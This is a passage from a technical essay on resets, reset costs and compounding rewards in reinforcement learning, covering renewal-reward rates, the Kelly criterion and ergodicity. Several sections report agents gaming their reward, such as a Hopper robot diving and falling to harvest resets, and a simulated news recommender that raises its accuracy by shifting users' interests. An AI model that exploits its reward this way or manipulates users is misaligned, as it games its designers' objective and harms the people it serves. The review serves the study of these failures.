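No episode with the reset action exceeded the ceiling, yet learning collapsed, as Metoyer had predicted. Agents trained on the task reward alone had a mean area of 0.286, so with the reset action available, the intrinsic reward was worse than none. This comparison is weaker because it used different random seeds and the task-only runs varied widely. However, *Satisfied, Not Solving* found the same pattern with matched seeds and a hand-designed reward. In that paper, 11 of 20 runs solved the task with the task reward alone, compared with 1 of 20 with an intrinsic reward that the agent could reset.

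In that earlier experiment, solving the task could earn more reward than giving up on it. The intrinsic return could not exceed 0.75, while Metoyer found routes that solved the task and returned at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts. The best of these routes included one or two resets before reaching the goal. The trained agents returned only about 0.7. With the reset action, 2 of 80 runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The route calculations assume that the agent can see the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only a small area in front of them. Even so, they suggest that the agents failed to learn much better behaviour that was available under the same reward.

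The agents did not become fixated on the reset either. Late in training, those in the later experiment pressed it on 7.9 per cent of steps, less than the 14.3 per cent expected from choosing among the seven actions at random. Their behaviour remained close to random, probably because one press uses up the intrinsic reward for progress. The needs for picking up, dropping and opening do not grow back, so after a press the agent earns no intrinsic reward for taking the key or unlocking the door in that episode. An agent acting at random presses the reset within about seven steps on average, probably well before it reaches the key. Metoyer did not test this explanation, and it would not by itself explain results worse than those of task-only training.

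Agents can also get stuck in a loop that loses reward overall. In the earlier experiment, with no reset action but with needs that grew back quickly, 18 of 20 runs ended with the agent repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up. Each pick-up earned a little reward by relieving one need, but the other needs grew and reduced reward by more. When needs grew even faster, agents caught in this loop had an average return of −0.94, although solving the task would have earned at least 0.97 on every layout checked. This shows why Bahrpeyma's correction matters in practice, since a learner may follow the steps that earn reward and miss the loss over the whole loop. The loop did not last in a second task. In DoorKey, at a slower growth rate, 9 of 20 runs ended in the loop, but none of 20 did when Metoyer turned off PPO's rescaling of advantages.

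A price on each press prevented the collapse in the earlier experiment:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Mean area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 0.042 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 0.147 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.601 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.816 |
| No reset action | 20 of 20 | 0.901 |

Metoyer had expected a penalty of 0.1 to be too low, but every run solved the task with it, though more slowly than without the action. On a simplified version of the grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, which may be why a penalty of 0.01 helped so little. The later experiment tested only presses without a penalty on this one task, so it does not show what penalty would have protected the reward found by the search.

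## Deciding who may reset and what a reset costs

In Metoyer's first experiment with a reset action, every agent learned the task once the penalty for each reset was large enough. Setting such a penalty in other tasks requires knowing who can cause a reset and what it costs.

### Four ways to bring about a reset

| Who or what decides | Example | How the agent could gain |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | A reset every 1,000 steps | By timing its work around the reset |
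| A trigger in the agent's behaviour | A reset whenever the robot falls | By causing the trigger |
| The agent | A reset action | By using it whenever it pays |
| A person | A technician tidies the table | By leaving work for the technician |

An agent may also learn to avoid resets that people impose, which is a separate problem.

Some systems mix these types. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), which studies robots that must avoid collisions, describes an earlier method in which the agent learns one policy for the task and another for returning to a safe starting state. In *ENPIRE* (2026), an agent that trains real robots uses tool calls to restore the scene after each attempt. For delicate jobs, it sets the scene to the start of the hardest phase, such as just before the robot inserts a pin. This reset does part of the task for the robot, so the success rate applies only to the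 remaining phase.

### Why resets help learning

Designers cannot just abolish resets, because agents usually learn worse without them. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) took two robot models that had already learned from demonstrations, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, and trained them further on simulated pick-and-place tasks of 80 steps each. Between resets, the robot began each task in whatever scene the last one had left. Both models succeeded 65 per cent of the time when the scene was reset before every task. When it was reset only every 32 tasks, OpenVLA never succeeded and SpatialVLA succeeded 2 per cent of the time. Objects drifted across the table and eventually out of reach, after which no action could earn a reward.

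Returning the arm to its usual pose before each task, which needs no human help, raised SpatialVLA's success rate to 14 per cent with the same rare resets. Adding a script that reset the scene whenever an object was out of reach raised it to 64 per cent. The script also did best when every method was limited to 1,000 resets. Training the robot to put objects back did no better than periodic resets, because putting them back was as hard to learn as the original tasks.

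A robot could in principle exploit the script by pushing an object off the table to get a fresh scene, but it would gain nothing by doing so in the separate single-task trials that produced the 64 per cent. Models trained with a reset every four tasks also coped better with unfamiliar arrangements of objects than models trained with a reset before every task.

Wan and colleagues found a similar dependence on resets in five simulated control tasks. They trained agents without resets, then repeated the training with a small chance of a random reset at each step. With the algorithm SAC, resets tripled the improvement over random behaviour in HumanoidStandup, where a robot lying on the floor must stand up, and increased it about fifteenfold in Swimmer, where a snake-like robot must move forward. They made almost no difference in Pusher. These figures use the best of three reset probabilities,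 which slightly overstates the benefit of resets.

The recordings suggest that resets helped for two reasons. The standing robot got stuck in a poor position, and a reset moved it out. The swimming robot kept turning the same way, so the angle it observed drifted towards −50 radians and it was always in unfamiliar states. When the researchers recorded the angle within a single turn, SAC without resets improved on random behaviour by eleven times as much as before. Resets in Swimmer had therefore largely been making up for a poor description of the state.

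*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) also found that resets helped agents explore. Without regular resets, a simulated arm often stayed still or jammed against its joint limit. Making the policy more random whenever performance stalled recovered much of the performance lost without resets.

A trainer can get these benefits without letting the agent gain from resets. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, trained agents on a 120-by-120 grid with a goal 40 steps from the start. At every step, the program returned the agent to the start with a fixed probability. The algorithm did not learn from that jump, so resets changed which states the agent visited but not the value of any action, and the best policy stayed the same.

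Moderate reset rates sped up the agents' learning more than they sped up a random walker's search for the goal. Resets cut off roundabout routes, so the routes that reached the goal were shorter and carried its value back to the start in fewer episodes. At their best settings, resets at fixed intervals sped up learning more than random resets did, but random resets helped over a wider range of settings. In a harder task, where a car must build up momentum to leave a valley, resets helped only when the valley was deep and the only reward was at the top.

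### The reward rate over reset cycles

If rewards after a reset count towards the same total, the agent can profit from the reset itself. The reward rate shows by how much. Call the stretch from one reset to the next a cycle. Let R be the reward the agent collects in a cycle, T the number of steps, including any taken by the reset, and c the cost charged for the reset. After n cycles, the agent's reward per step is

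(R₁ + … + Rₙ − nc) / (T₁ + … + Tₙ)

Dividing the top and bottom by n turns both sums into averages. If the cycles are independent and statistically alike, these averages approach their expected values as n grows, which gives

reward rate = (E[R] − c) / E[T]

By the renewal-reward theorem, the long-run reward rate is the expected reward per cycle divided by the expected cycle length. Suppose half the cycles earn 5 points in 1 step and half earn 9 points in 9 steps. With no reset cost, the true rate is 7/5 = 1.4 points per step. Averaging the rates of the individual cycles gives (5 + 1)/2 = 3, because it gives a one-step cycle as much weight as a nine-step one.

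*On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses the theorem to connect the reward rate with discounting. If a free reset happens with probability 1 − γ at each step, a cycle lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average and its expected reward equals the discounted return. The reward rate is therefore (1 − γ) times the discounted return. No policy can make these resets more frequent, so the same policies maximise both quantities.

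When the agent does influence the resets, it helps to write the formula as

reward rate = ρ − cf

where ρ = E[R]/E[T] is the reward per step before reset costs and f = 1/E[T] is the number of resets per step. Take a careful robot that earns 1 point per step and falls once in 1,000 steps, and a reckless one that earns 1.5 points per step and falls every 20 steps. A fall triggers a reset.

| Cost of a reset | Careful | Reckless |
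|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.90 | −3.50 |

The two policies are equally good when the cost is

c = (ρ₂ − ρ₁) / (f₂ − f₁) = 0.5 / 0.049 ≈ 10.2

Any lower penalty favours the reckless robot. For the shelving robot, the same calculation gives a break-even penalty of 2 points, well below the earlier penalty of 5.

### What agents do when resets are cheap

The standard reward for Hopper, the one-legged robot, is mainly 1 point per step for not falling plus its forward speed. In an ordinary episode, a robot that falls loses all the later points for staying up. Farrahi and Mahmood instead let the reward continue after the robot fell and the program stood it up again. The robot then lost only 1 point per fall, which amounts to a reset cost of 1.

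The agent learned to dive forward, fall and start again, since diving is faster than hopping. In most runs it earned a higher average reward than an agent trained on episodes, but it collected less than 1,000 points between resets. A robot that stands still collects about 1,000 points in 1,000 steps. Removing the constant reward of one point per step and subtracting 500 points for each fall fixed the problem, and the agent then did as well as one trained on episodes.

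The comparison of continuing and episodic training by Wan and colleagues shows how large this trade can be. On the robot tasks, they used four standard algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) and charged 10 points for each fall or flip. Each agent trained for 3 million steps, with ten runs per setting, and the researchers then ran both kinds of policy for 10,000 steps with rewards continuing across resets. These are the averages for Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot:

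| Algorithm | Reward per step, episodic training | Reward per step, continuing training | Resets, episodic | Resets, continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5.68 | 6.12 | 43.6 | 330.9 |
| TD3 | 5.67 | 7.92 | 0.4 | 111.6 |
| SAC | 6.16 | 8.01 | 1.4 | 163.5 |
| PPO | 5.30 | 7.65 | 66.0 | 171.5 |

With SAC, the continuing policy fell about once every 61 steps and still earned 30 per cent more reward per step. The difference for DDPG is small enough to be due to chance.

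The pattern is common in other tasks but not universal. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, SAC's continuing policy earned more reward than its episodic one (13.07 against 8.57) with fewer resets (0.3 against 6.7). On Walker2d, PPO's continuing policy earned less than its episodic one (4.52 against 5.14) and reset more often (74 times against 10). In six Atari games, continuing training usually brought more reward and more resets, although in Breakout SAC's continuing policy reset far less often than its episodic one.

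### When frequent resetting is an exploit

If 10 points is the right penalty for a reset on Humanoid, SAC's continuing policy is better than its episodic one, because the designer's penalty already accounts for the falls.

If the true cost is higher than 10, the same behaviour is an exploit. Assuming that the published rates include the penalty, adding it back gives 8.17 points per step for the continuing policy and still about 6.16 for the episodic one. The break-even cost is then

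(8.17 − 6.16) / (0.01635 − 0.00014) ≈ 124

Above 124 points per reset, the episodic policy is better. The ranking can also change if resets take time. In the simulator a reset is immediate, but on a real robot someone has to pick the machine up. If a reset takes d steps in which the robot earns nothing, every cycle is d steps longer. At d = 100, the continuing policy earns about 3.1 points per step before penalties and the episodic one about 6.1. The continuing policy loses its lead once a reset takes more than about 20 steps, which is less than a second of simulated time. A policy that does well in the simulator by falling often would therefore almost certainly do poorly on a physical robot.

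A second experiment makes the case for frequent resets weaker still. Wan and colleagues retrained the agents with a reset cost of 1 or 100. The rewards below exclude that cost, and the resets are again per 10,000 steps:

| Task and algorithm | Reward per step, cost 1 | Reward per step, cost 100 | Resets, cost 1 | Resets, cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, TD3 | 6.21 | 7.78 | 274.6 | 5.5 |
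| Humanoid, SAC | 7.64 | 7.61 | 215.3 | 2.2 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 7.66 | 6.28 | 201.7 | 111.8 |
| Ant, TD3 | 6.88 | 4.33 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Ant, PPO | 2.34 | 4.08 | 204.9 | 5.5 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 5.84 | 5.75 | 76.4 | 197.8 |

For TD3 on Humanoid, the policy trained with a reset cost of 100 collected more reward and reset less often than the one trained with the low cost, so it would be the better choice at any cost, including zero. Under the low cost, TD3 had failed to find a better way of running, and its frequent resets were neither optimal nor a successful exploit. SAC lost almost no reward when it reset a hundredth as often. The break-even cost for SAC's earlier continuing policy was 124 against the episodic policy, but it is only about 35 against this low-reset policy, because the episodic policy was a weak baseline.

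A high reset penalty can also make learning worse. On Ant, a four-legged robot, TD3 earned over a third less reward with the higher penalty but reset no less often. On Humanoid, PPO's policy trained with a penalty of 1 would earn 5.64 points per step if each reset were penalized by 100, compared with 5.16 for the policy trained with a penalty of 100. SAC reset more often on Walker2d with the higher penalty, but the runs varied so much that the increase may be due to chance.

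Wan and colleagues conclude that the reset cost is both part of the task and a setting to tune for learning. A designer can train with whatever cost works best, but should compare the finished policies at the task's true cost.

### Leaving the decision to the agent

In principle, an agent that chooses its own resets should do at least as well as one that the program resets after every fall, because it can avoid unnecessary resets. Wan and colleagues tested this by removing the automatic resets and adding an action that set the probability of a reset at each step.

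Many agents reached a similar reward rate to before, and PPO did better on HalfCheetah and Ant, but every algorithm did considerably worse on Humanoid. There, DDPG's reward fell from 6.12 to 4.10 per step, below the 4.6 or so that random actions earn with automatic resets. Its policy reset about 3,120 times in 10,000 steps, or once every three steps, although the runs varied widely. An agent that resets itself must learn to recognise when it cannot get up again, a state that agents with automatic resets hardly ever see.

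Exploration causes some of the frequent resetting. An agent that chooses its reset probability uniformly at random resets every second step on average, so it rarely gets far from the start. The researchers had to reduce the randomness of this action and begin training with much lower reset probabilities. Frequent resets early in training are therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to benefit from them.

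Language-model agents can also be poor at deciding when to reset. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested a general-purpose agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover. The agent's instructions already explained when to reset. Moving that rule into a script, which reset the game whenever it was over, closed 34 to 60 per cent of the gap to an agent built specially for these games. The experiment does not separate the effect of better control from that of extra computation, but it suggests that a simple reset rule is better left to a program.

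### Limiting how often resets happen

Hisaki and Ono (2024), in *RVI-SAC*, set the reset cost automatically. The designer chooses the highest acceptable frequency of resets, ε, and the algorithm looks for the policy that solves

maximise ρ, subject to f ≤ ε

During training it charges a cost λ for each reset and keeps adjusting it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(f − ε))

The cost λ rises while resets are more frequent than the limit and falls while they are rarer. For a given λ, the agent maximises ρ − λf, the earlier reward rate with c = λ. A separate network estimates f.

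The experiments used a limit of one reset per 1,000 steps. In Wan and colleagues' study, SAC's continuing policy on Humanoid reset 16 times as often. A frequency limit also stays equally strict if the designer rescales the rewards, whereas a fixed cost of 10 has only a tenth of its former effect if every reward becomes ten times as large. Hisaki and Ono compared fixed costs of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500 on Ant. A cost of 10 worked best, so a poorly chosen cost can worsen performance.

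The designer still has to choose the limit ε instead of the penalty λ. While the agent is below the limit, λ can fall to zero, and an agent that gains reward from resets can then use up its whole allowance. The final value of λ is a useful check because it is roughly the reward the agent would gain from one more reset. If λ settles at 40 points and a reset really costs 400, the agent is still making resets that gain less than they cost, and the limit should be lower.

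### When a reset leaves something behind

The formula for the reward rate assumes that every cycle starts afresh. In practice, something often survives a reset, such as a file the agent wrote or a user whose tastes have changed. An agent could then act in one episode to raise its reward in the next. Training each episode separately should remove this incentive, because the later reward never counts towards the earlier episode's score.

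Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that this protection can fail. In their test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its previous choice as well:

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. The agents trained with γ = 0, so each step was in effect a separate episode, and the previous choice carried over from the last one. An agent that maximizes only its immediate reward should always defect, although constant defection earns −0.5 per step and constant cooperation earns 0.

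Agents trained with REINFORCE alone defected almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning, in which one learning process adjusts another. It trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that had cooperated on the step before a comparison scored higher in it, so the process copied them. With large populations and frequent comparisons, cooperation often became common, even though the reward function and the agents' own discount factor had not changed.

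A learner can also respond to the incentive without meta-learning. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, again with γ = 0. An agent that tends to repeat its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. It therefore overestimates the value of cooperating for the current step.

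Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. The trainer runs several copies of the environment and moves each agent to a different copy at every step. If an agent cooperates, the benefit goes to the next agent in that copy, a competitor. The shelving robot would work at a different shelf after each reset, so preparing a shelf for an easy next episode would help another robot.

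Swapping brought cooperation close to its original low level in most versions of the test, although cooperation still reached about 20 per cent with ten agents and a comparison after every step. Swapping works because the trainer compares agents with one another. If it compared whole populations instead, a population whose members all cooperated would score best, and the incentive to cooperate would return.

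Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. The system could therefore become more accurate by changing its users as well as by predicting them better. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and swapping did not prevent this. This may be because recommendations shift users' interests whether or not the system gains from it, so moving the agents around leaves much of the change in place.

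## Rewards that compound across episodes

Krueger and colleagues studied effects that survive a reset. Conversely, training may reset something that carries over once the agent is in use. For example, a trading agent may begin every training episode with the same capital, but its owner has only one account, and each month starts with the balance left from the month before.

The shelving robot's points are added across episodes. Each item earns 1 point however many the robot already has, and a bad episode doesn't reduce what it can earn in the next one. Returns on capital are multiplied instead, so a loss shrinks the base for every later gain. After a 40 per cent loss, the owner needs a gain of 67 per cent to get back to the starting amount.

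### A bet that wins on average and ruins the player

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, use a coin toss to show what this does to a learning agent. Heads adds 50 per cent to the player's capital and tails removes 40 per cent. The expected factor per round is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

so the average capital of a large crowd of players grows by 5 per cent per round. But a single player who keeps going will see about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies the capital by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The long-run factor per round is therefore

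√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5 per cent. Both figures are correct. After two rounds the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the starting capital. Their average is 1.1025, or 1.05 squared, yet three of the four players have lost money. As the rounds go on, an ever smaller share of players holds the gains that keep the average rising.

Now suppose a trainer resets the stake to 100 every ten rounds. The average final stake is 100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163. An episode with five heads and five tails ends at 59, and only 38 per cent of episodes end above 100, because that takes at least six heads. Without resets, ten evenly split episodes in a row would reduce a stake of 100 to about 0.5.

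Training on the average favours playing with the full stake even when the agent pays for each refill. If it pays 100 for each new stake and keeps whatever is left at the end, it still makes an average profit of 63 per episode, whereas refusing to play earns nothing. The refill matters because it prevents a loss in one episode from reducing the stake in the next. Someone whose losses carry over from one episode to the next does not have that protection.

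### From products to logarithms

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the factors by which capital changes in each round. Starting from W₀, the capital after n rounds is

Wₙ = W₀ · x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(Wₙ / W₀) = log x₁ + log x₂ + … + log xₙ

If the rounds are independent and have the same distribution, the average of these logarithms approaches E[log x], the expected value of log x, as n grows. The growth factor per round therefore approaches exp(E[log x]), so maximising E[log x] gives the fastest long-run growth.

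If the player stakes only a fraction F of the capital each time, heads multiplies the capital by 1 + 0.5F and tails by 1 − 0.4F. The quantity to maximise is

½ log(1 + 0.5F) + ½ log(1 − 0.4F)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

0.5 / (1 + 0.5F) = 0.4 / (1 − 0.4F)

and so F = 0.25. The growth factor is then √(1.125 × 0.9) ≈ 1.006 per round. Any constant stake above half the capital makes it shrink in the long run.

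| | Stake everything | Stake a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Average after 10 rounds | 1.63 | 1.13 |
| Even split after 10 rounds | 0.59 | 1.06 |
| Even split after 100 rounds, no reset | 0.005 | 1.86 |

This is the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give its usual form for a bet that wins with probability p and pays r for every unit lost:

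share of capital to risk = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

In the coin toss, p is 0.5 and r is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, so the player should risk a tenth of the capital. The player loses 40 per cent of the stake on tails, so the stake should again be a quarter of the capital.

*KellyBench* is an environment in which a language model bets on a whole season of English football. The reward after each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, so the rewards add up to log(final bankroll / initial bankroll). If the player stakes a fixed fraction, a round's change in log capital is the same whether the capital is 100 or 1, so resetting the capital gives the player no advantage. Ten evenly split episodes at full stake add up to 10 × log 0.59 = −5.3 with or without resets. Investment firms multiply the returns of successive periods for a similar reason.

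Maximising the expected logarithm is not the same as maximising the expected product, even though a path with a larger product always has a larger logarithm. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) gives an example with two actions. The first always leads to a product of 4. The second has an average base-2 logarithm of 5/3, equivalent to a product of about 3.2, but its expected product is higher than 4. Maximising the expected logarithm therefore selects the first action, while maximising the expected product selects the second. Switching to logarithms for computational convenience can change the agent's choice, so a designer has to decide which objective to use.

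### Ergodicity

A process is ergodic if the average over many runs at one moment equals the average over one very long run. Rolling a die is ergodic because a thousand people rolling once and one person rolling a thousand times both average about 3.5. The coin toss is not ergodic because the average capital across many players grows while almost every player's capital shrinks.

Switching to the reward rate does not help, because that objective still averages over all possible runs before taking the long-term limit. Staking everything therefore remains the best policy, as Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) explain in their review, *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*.

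Resets do not make the two averages agree either. Stojkoski, Sandev and colleagues (2021) analysed a continuous version of random multiplicative growth that returns to its starting value at random times, in *Geometric Brownian Motion under Stochastic Resetting*. If the expected growth rate is μ and resets happen at a lower rate r, the average over infinitely many runs still grows exponentially, at rate μ − r, because it is dominated by rare runs that have gone a long time without a reset. Yet the long-run growth rate of any single run is zero, because it keeps returning to its starting value.

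The 2026 review also applies the idea to a delivery robot. The robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per step. A direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where there is a 1 per cent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always goes through the crowd will eventually be destroyed and earn nothing from later deliveries.

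This problem is easier than the coin toss because longer episodes solve it. The robot's rewards add, and the safe route has the higher expected total once an episode covers 23 trips or more. The direct route has the higher total only in shorter episodes, such as single trips with a new robot supplied after every accident. In the coin toss, staking everything has the highest expected value however long the episode is.

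### Learning the right transformation

Would a standard algorithm really learn to ruin itself? In the 2023 experiments, Baumann and colleagues let PPO choose what fraction to stake in each round. They trained it for 100,000 episodes, then ran the finished policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds, starting from 100. They repeated this with two other rewards:

| Reward during training | Median final capital | Mean final capital |
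|---|---|---|
| Change in capital | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log capital | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in transformed capital | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The first agent had not failed at its stated objective. When the researchers ran its policy a million times instead of 100, the mean rose to about 48,000, well above the 15,883 of the agent trained on logarithms. A few enormous wins, too rare to appear in 100 runs, had made the risky policy look good during training.

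The agent in the last row used a transformation learned from data. The algorithm watches one run and estimates v(u), the variance of the next change when the capital is u. It then computes

h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u), up to x

and rewards the agent for changes in h. In the coin toss, the typical change is proportional to the capital, so √v(u) is some constant times u, and the integral is a logarithm. If rewards simply add and their spread never changes, v is constant and h is a straight line, which leaves the ranking of policies as it was. The method can therefore find out from the data whether the rewards compound.

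The learned transformation gave a higher median than the logarithm, but that doesn't mean it is better. Staking exactly a quarter would give a median of about 49,800, so neither agent found the best fraction, and the authors note that the numbers vary between training runs. A fixed aversion to risk could not replace either transformation, because risk-averse agents trained with an exponential transformation common in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning always learned to stake nothing.

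Baumann and colleagues also tried the method with REINFORCE on two standard control tasks, changing the equipment between training and testing. In CartPole, they doubled the pole's length and the duration of the test, and the transformation helped slightly. For the reacher, a jointed arm that must touch a target, they made one link 50% longer. Standard REINFORCE then scored close to the minimum, while the agent with the transformation still did well. Each result covers five runs and measures how well a policy copes with altered equipment. The results are weak evidence about compounding, because nothing in either task multiplies the way capital does.

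### The geometric mean and longer episodes

The learned transformation needs a complete run before it can update anything. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid this by adding an estimate of long-run growth to the usual objective:

(1 − λ) × expected return + λ × growth estimate

When quantities multiply, the natural estimate is the geometric mean of the growth factors, which is 0.949 for the coin toss. But ordinary rewards can be negative, in which case the roots may not exist and the ratio of two negative totals looks like growth. Sheng and Baumann therefore add up the last N rewards, take the Nth root of the total's absolute value, and restore its sign.

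This raised both the median and the mean score over ordinary multi-step Q-learning in Lunar Lander and CartPole for some values of λ above zero. Every value tested helped in Lunar Lander, and most did in CartPole. But the root of a sum is no longer a geometric mean. Lunar Lander used N = 2, so a total of 100 counts as 10 and a total of 4 counts as 2. The gain may come from shrinking large rewards, which can steady learning whether or not rewards compound.

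A third approach in the 2026 review does not alter the rewards. Instead, the agent faces the same choice between a safe and a risky action many times in one episode, carrying its capital forward. With the coin toss's factors and a safe action that leaves capital unchanged, an agent that maximises expected value should take the risky action when the chance of losing is below 56 per cent, while one that maximises growth should take it only below 44 per cent. Agents trained on single rounds switched at the expected-value threshold, and those trained on longer sequences switched near the growth threshold.

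The longer sequences probably work because the agent hardly ever sees the rare runs that keep the expected value high. If so, the result depends on how many runs the trainer samples, and a large enough sample would restore the old policy. The review describes all three methods as starting points, tested only on simple tasks. It also notes that there is still no good measure of how far a typical benchmark departs from ergodicity.

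### When capital reaches zero

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a policy with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything has the same expected log capital as one with a 50 per cent chance. If one attempt in a group loses everything, the group's average is also minus infinity and is useless as a baseline.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, which trains teams of language-model agents, handle this with a bounded version of the Kelly objective for tasks such as maximising wealth. If Rᵢ is the log growth of attempt i, its advantage is

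Aᵢ = (1/β) · (exp(βRᵢ) / group mean of exp(βR) − 1)

As β approaches zero, this becomes Rᵢ minus the group's mean, which is the pure logarithmic objective. At β = 1 it compares final wealth directly. For values in between, no advantage can fall below −1/β. Zarov and colleagues use β = 0.2582, which puts the floor at about −3.9. With that value, if one attempt doubles its capital, two break even and one loses everything, the advantages are about +1.9, +1.0, +1.0 and −3.9, compared with +1, 0, 0 and −1 at β = 1.

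Because of the bound, this objective is highest in the coin toss at a stake of about 34 per cent instead of 25, which lowers growth from 1.0062 to 1.0055 per round. That seems a small loss in exchange for advantages that stay finite.

An agent with a sound objective also needs accurate estimates. If the coin came up heads 45 per cent of the time instead of 50, the best stake would fall from 25 per cent of the capital to 2.5 per cent. A player who still staked a quarter would lose about 0.5 per cent per round. For this reason, professional gamblers often stake only part of what the Kelly formula recommends.

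*KellyBench* shows that a model can write the correct staking formula and still bet badly. Grady and colleagues ran five leading models of early 2026 through the 2023–24 season five times each. All five lost money on average, from 8 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 90 per cent for Kimi K2.5, and 6 of the 25 runs ended with nothing. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for cautious Kelly staking, never called it, and accidentally put 98 per cent of its remaining money on one match. The models' forecasts were also less accurate than the bookmakers' odds. Because the benchmark tested these models without training them on its reward, their losses are not evidence against a logarithmic objective.

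### When the plain average is right

Most task rewards do not multiply from one episode to the next. A language model that gets one question wrong is just as able to answer the next, and a robot that drops a box can still pick up another. In such tasks, taking the logarithm of the reward penalises variation that does no lasting harm.

The logarithm also needs positive quantities, and adding a constant to make them positive can change which option ranks higher. For example, a certain reward of 4 has a higher expected logarithm than an even chance of 1 or 9, because the geometric means are 4 and 3. Adding 10 to every reward changes the geometric means to 14 and about 14.5, so the gamble then ranks higher. Zero has a definite meaning for capital, but for points on a task it is often an arbitrary choice by the designer.

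Even when the reward is money, the plain average is the right measure if the episodes really are independent. A firm that can cover any loss, and that bets a fresh 100 on every toss and banks any gain, makes an average of 5 per toss. Over 1,000 tosses it expects to earn 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, so it is almost certain to come out ahead. Staking only 25 each time, the Kelly bet for a player whose whole capital is 100, would cut its expected profit by three quarters. Betting the full 100 ruins a player with one account, but it is the better policy for this firm because the firm restores the stake before every toss.

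## How investment returns are linked across deposits and withdrawals

The firm that bets a fresh 100 on every toss can work out what it won because it knows what it paid in. This is harder for an investment fund, whose value rises both when the manager invests well and when clients deposit money, much as an agent can gain items from a reset without earning them. Judging the manager requires separating the two effects. Analysts call deposits and withdrawals external flows, and since the 1960s they have developed methods for removing the effect of these flows from a manager's record. In this section, "return" means percentage gain, not a sum of rewards.

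### One account under three rules

Suppose a client gives a manager 100, which grows to 150. The client then adds 850, and the resulting 1,000 falls to 600. The final balance is six times the original 100, but only because of the deposit. The manager gained 50 per cent in the first period and lost 40 per cent in the second, the same returns as one heads and one tails in the coin toss.

Adding the two returns gives

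50% − 40% = +10%

Linking them, which means multiplying the growth factors, gives

1.5 × 0.6 − 1 = −10%

Adding the returns gives the wrong sign even without the deposit, since the original 100 would have ended at 90. The linked figure, −10 per cent, is the return on each unit of money that stayed in the account throughout. It is usually called the time-weighted return.

The client did much worse. Of the 950 paid in, 600 is left, a loss of 350 or about 37 per cent. The money-weighted return takes account of how much money the client had in the account and for how long. It is the constant rate at which the client's payments would have turned into the final balance, and another name for it is the internal rate of return. If the two periods are equally long and x is the growth factor per period, the first payment grows for two periods and the second for one:

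100x² + 850x = 600

The positive solution is x ≈ 0.655, a loss of 34.5 per cent per period or 57 per cent over both. At that rate, the 100 would shrink to 43 and the 850 to 557, for a total of 600. This two-period loss is larger than the client's 37 per cent loss because most of the money was in the account for only half the time.

The money-weighted return therefore depends on when the deposit arrives, even if the manager's gains and losses stay the same:

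| When the client adds 850 | Linked return | Money-weighted return over the whole span |
|---|---|---|
| After a tenth of the span | −10% | −40% |
| Halfway | −10% | −57% |
| After nine tenths of the span | −10% | −97% |

In the last row, the loss on nearly all the money occurs within a tenth of the period. A constant rate of loss that steep would leave almost nothing if it applied over the whole period.

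One measure can also show a gain when the other shows a loss. Clarfeld (1998), in *Time-Weighted Returns*, compares two investors in the same fund. Samantha invests $300 at the start and has $378 after three years. Barry invests $100 at the start of each year and ends with $270. The fund's linked return is 26 per cent for both of them, but Barry has lost $30. Samantha had more money in the fund during its two good years, while Barry did not have the full $300 invested until the third year, when the fund fell. Samantha's money-weighted return is about 8 per cent a year and Barry's about −5 per cent. The 26 per cent is the fairer measure of the manager, who did not choose Barry's dates, but Barry can learn little about his account from it.

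### Why linking removes the flows

If no money enters or leaves, let V₀, V₁, …, Vₙ be the fund's value at successive dates. The linked growth factor is

(V₁ / V₀) × (V₂ / V₁) × … × (Vₙ / Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ / V₀

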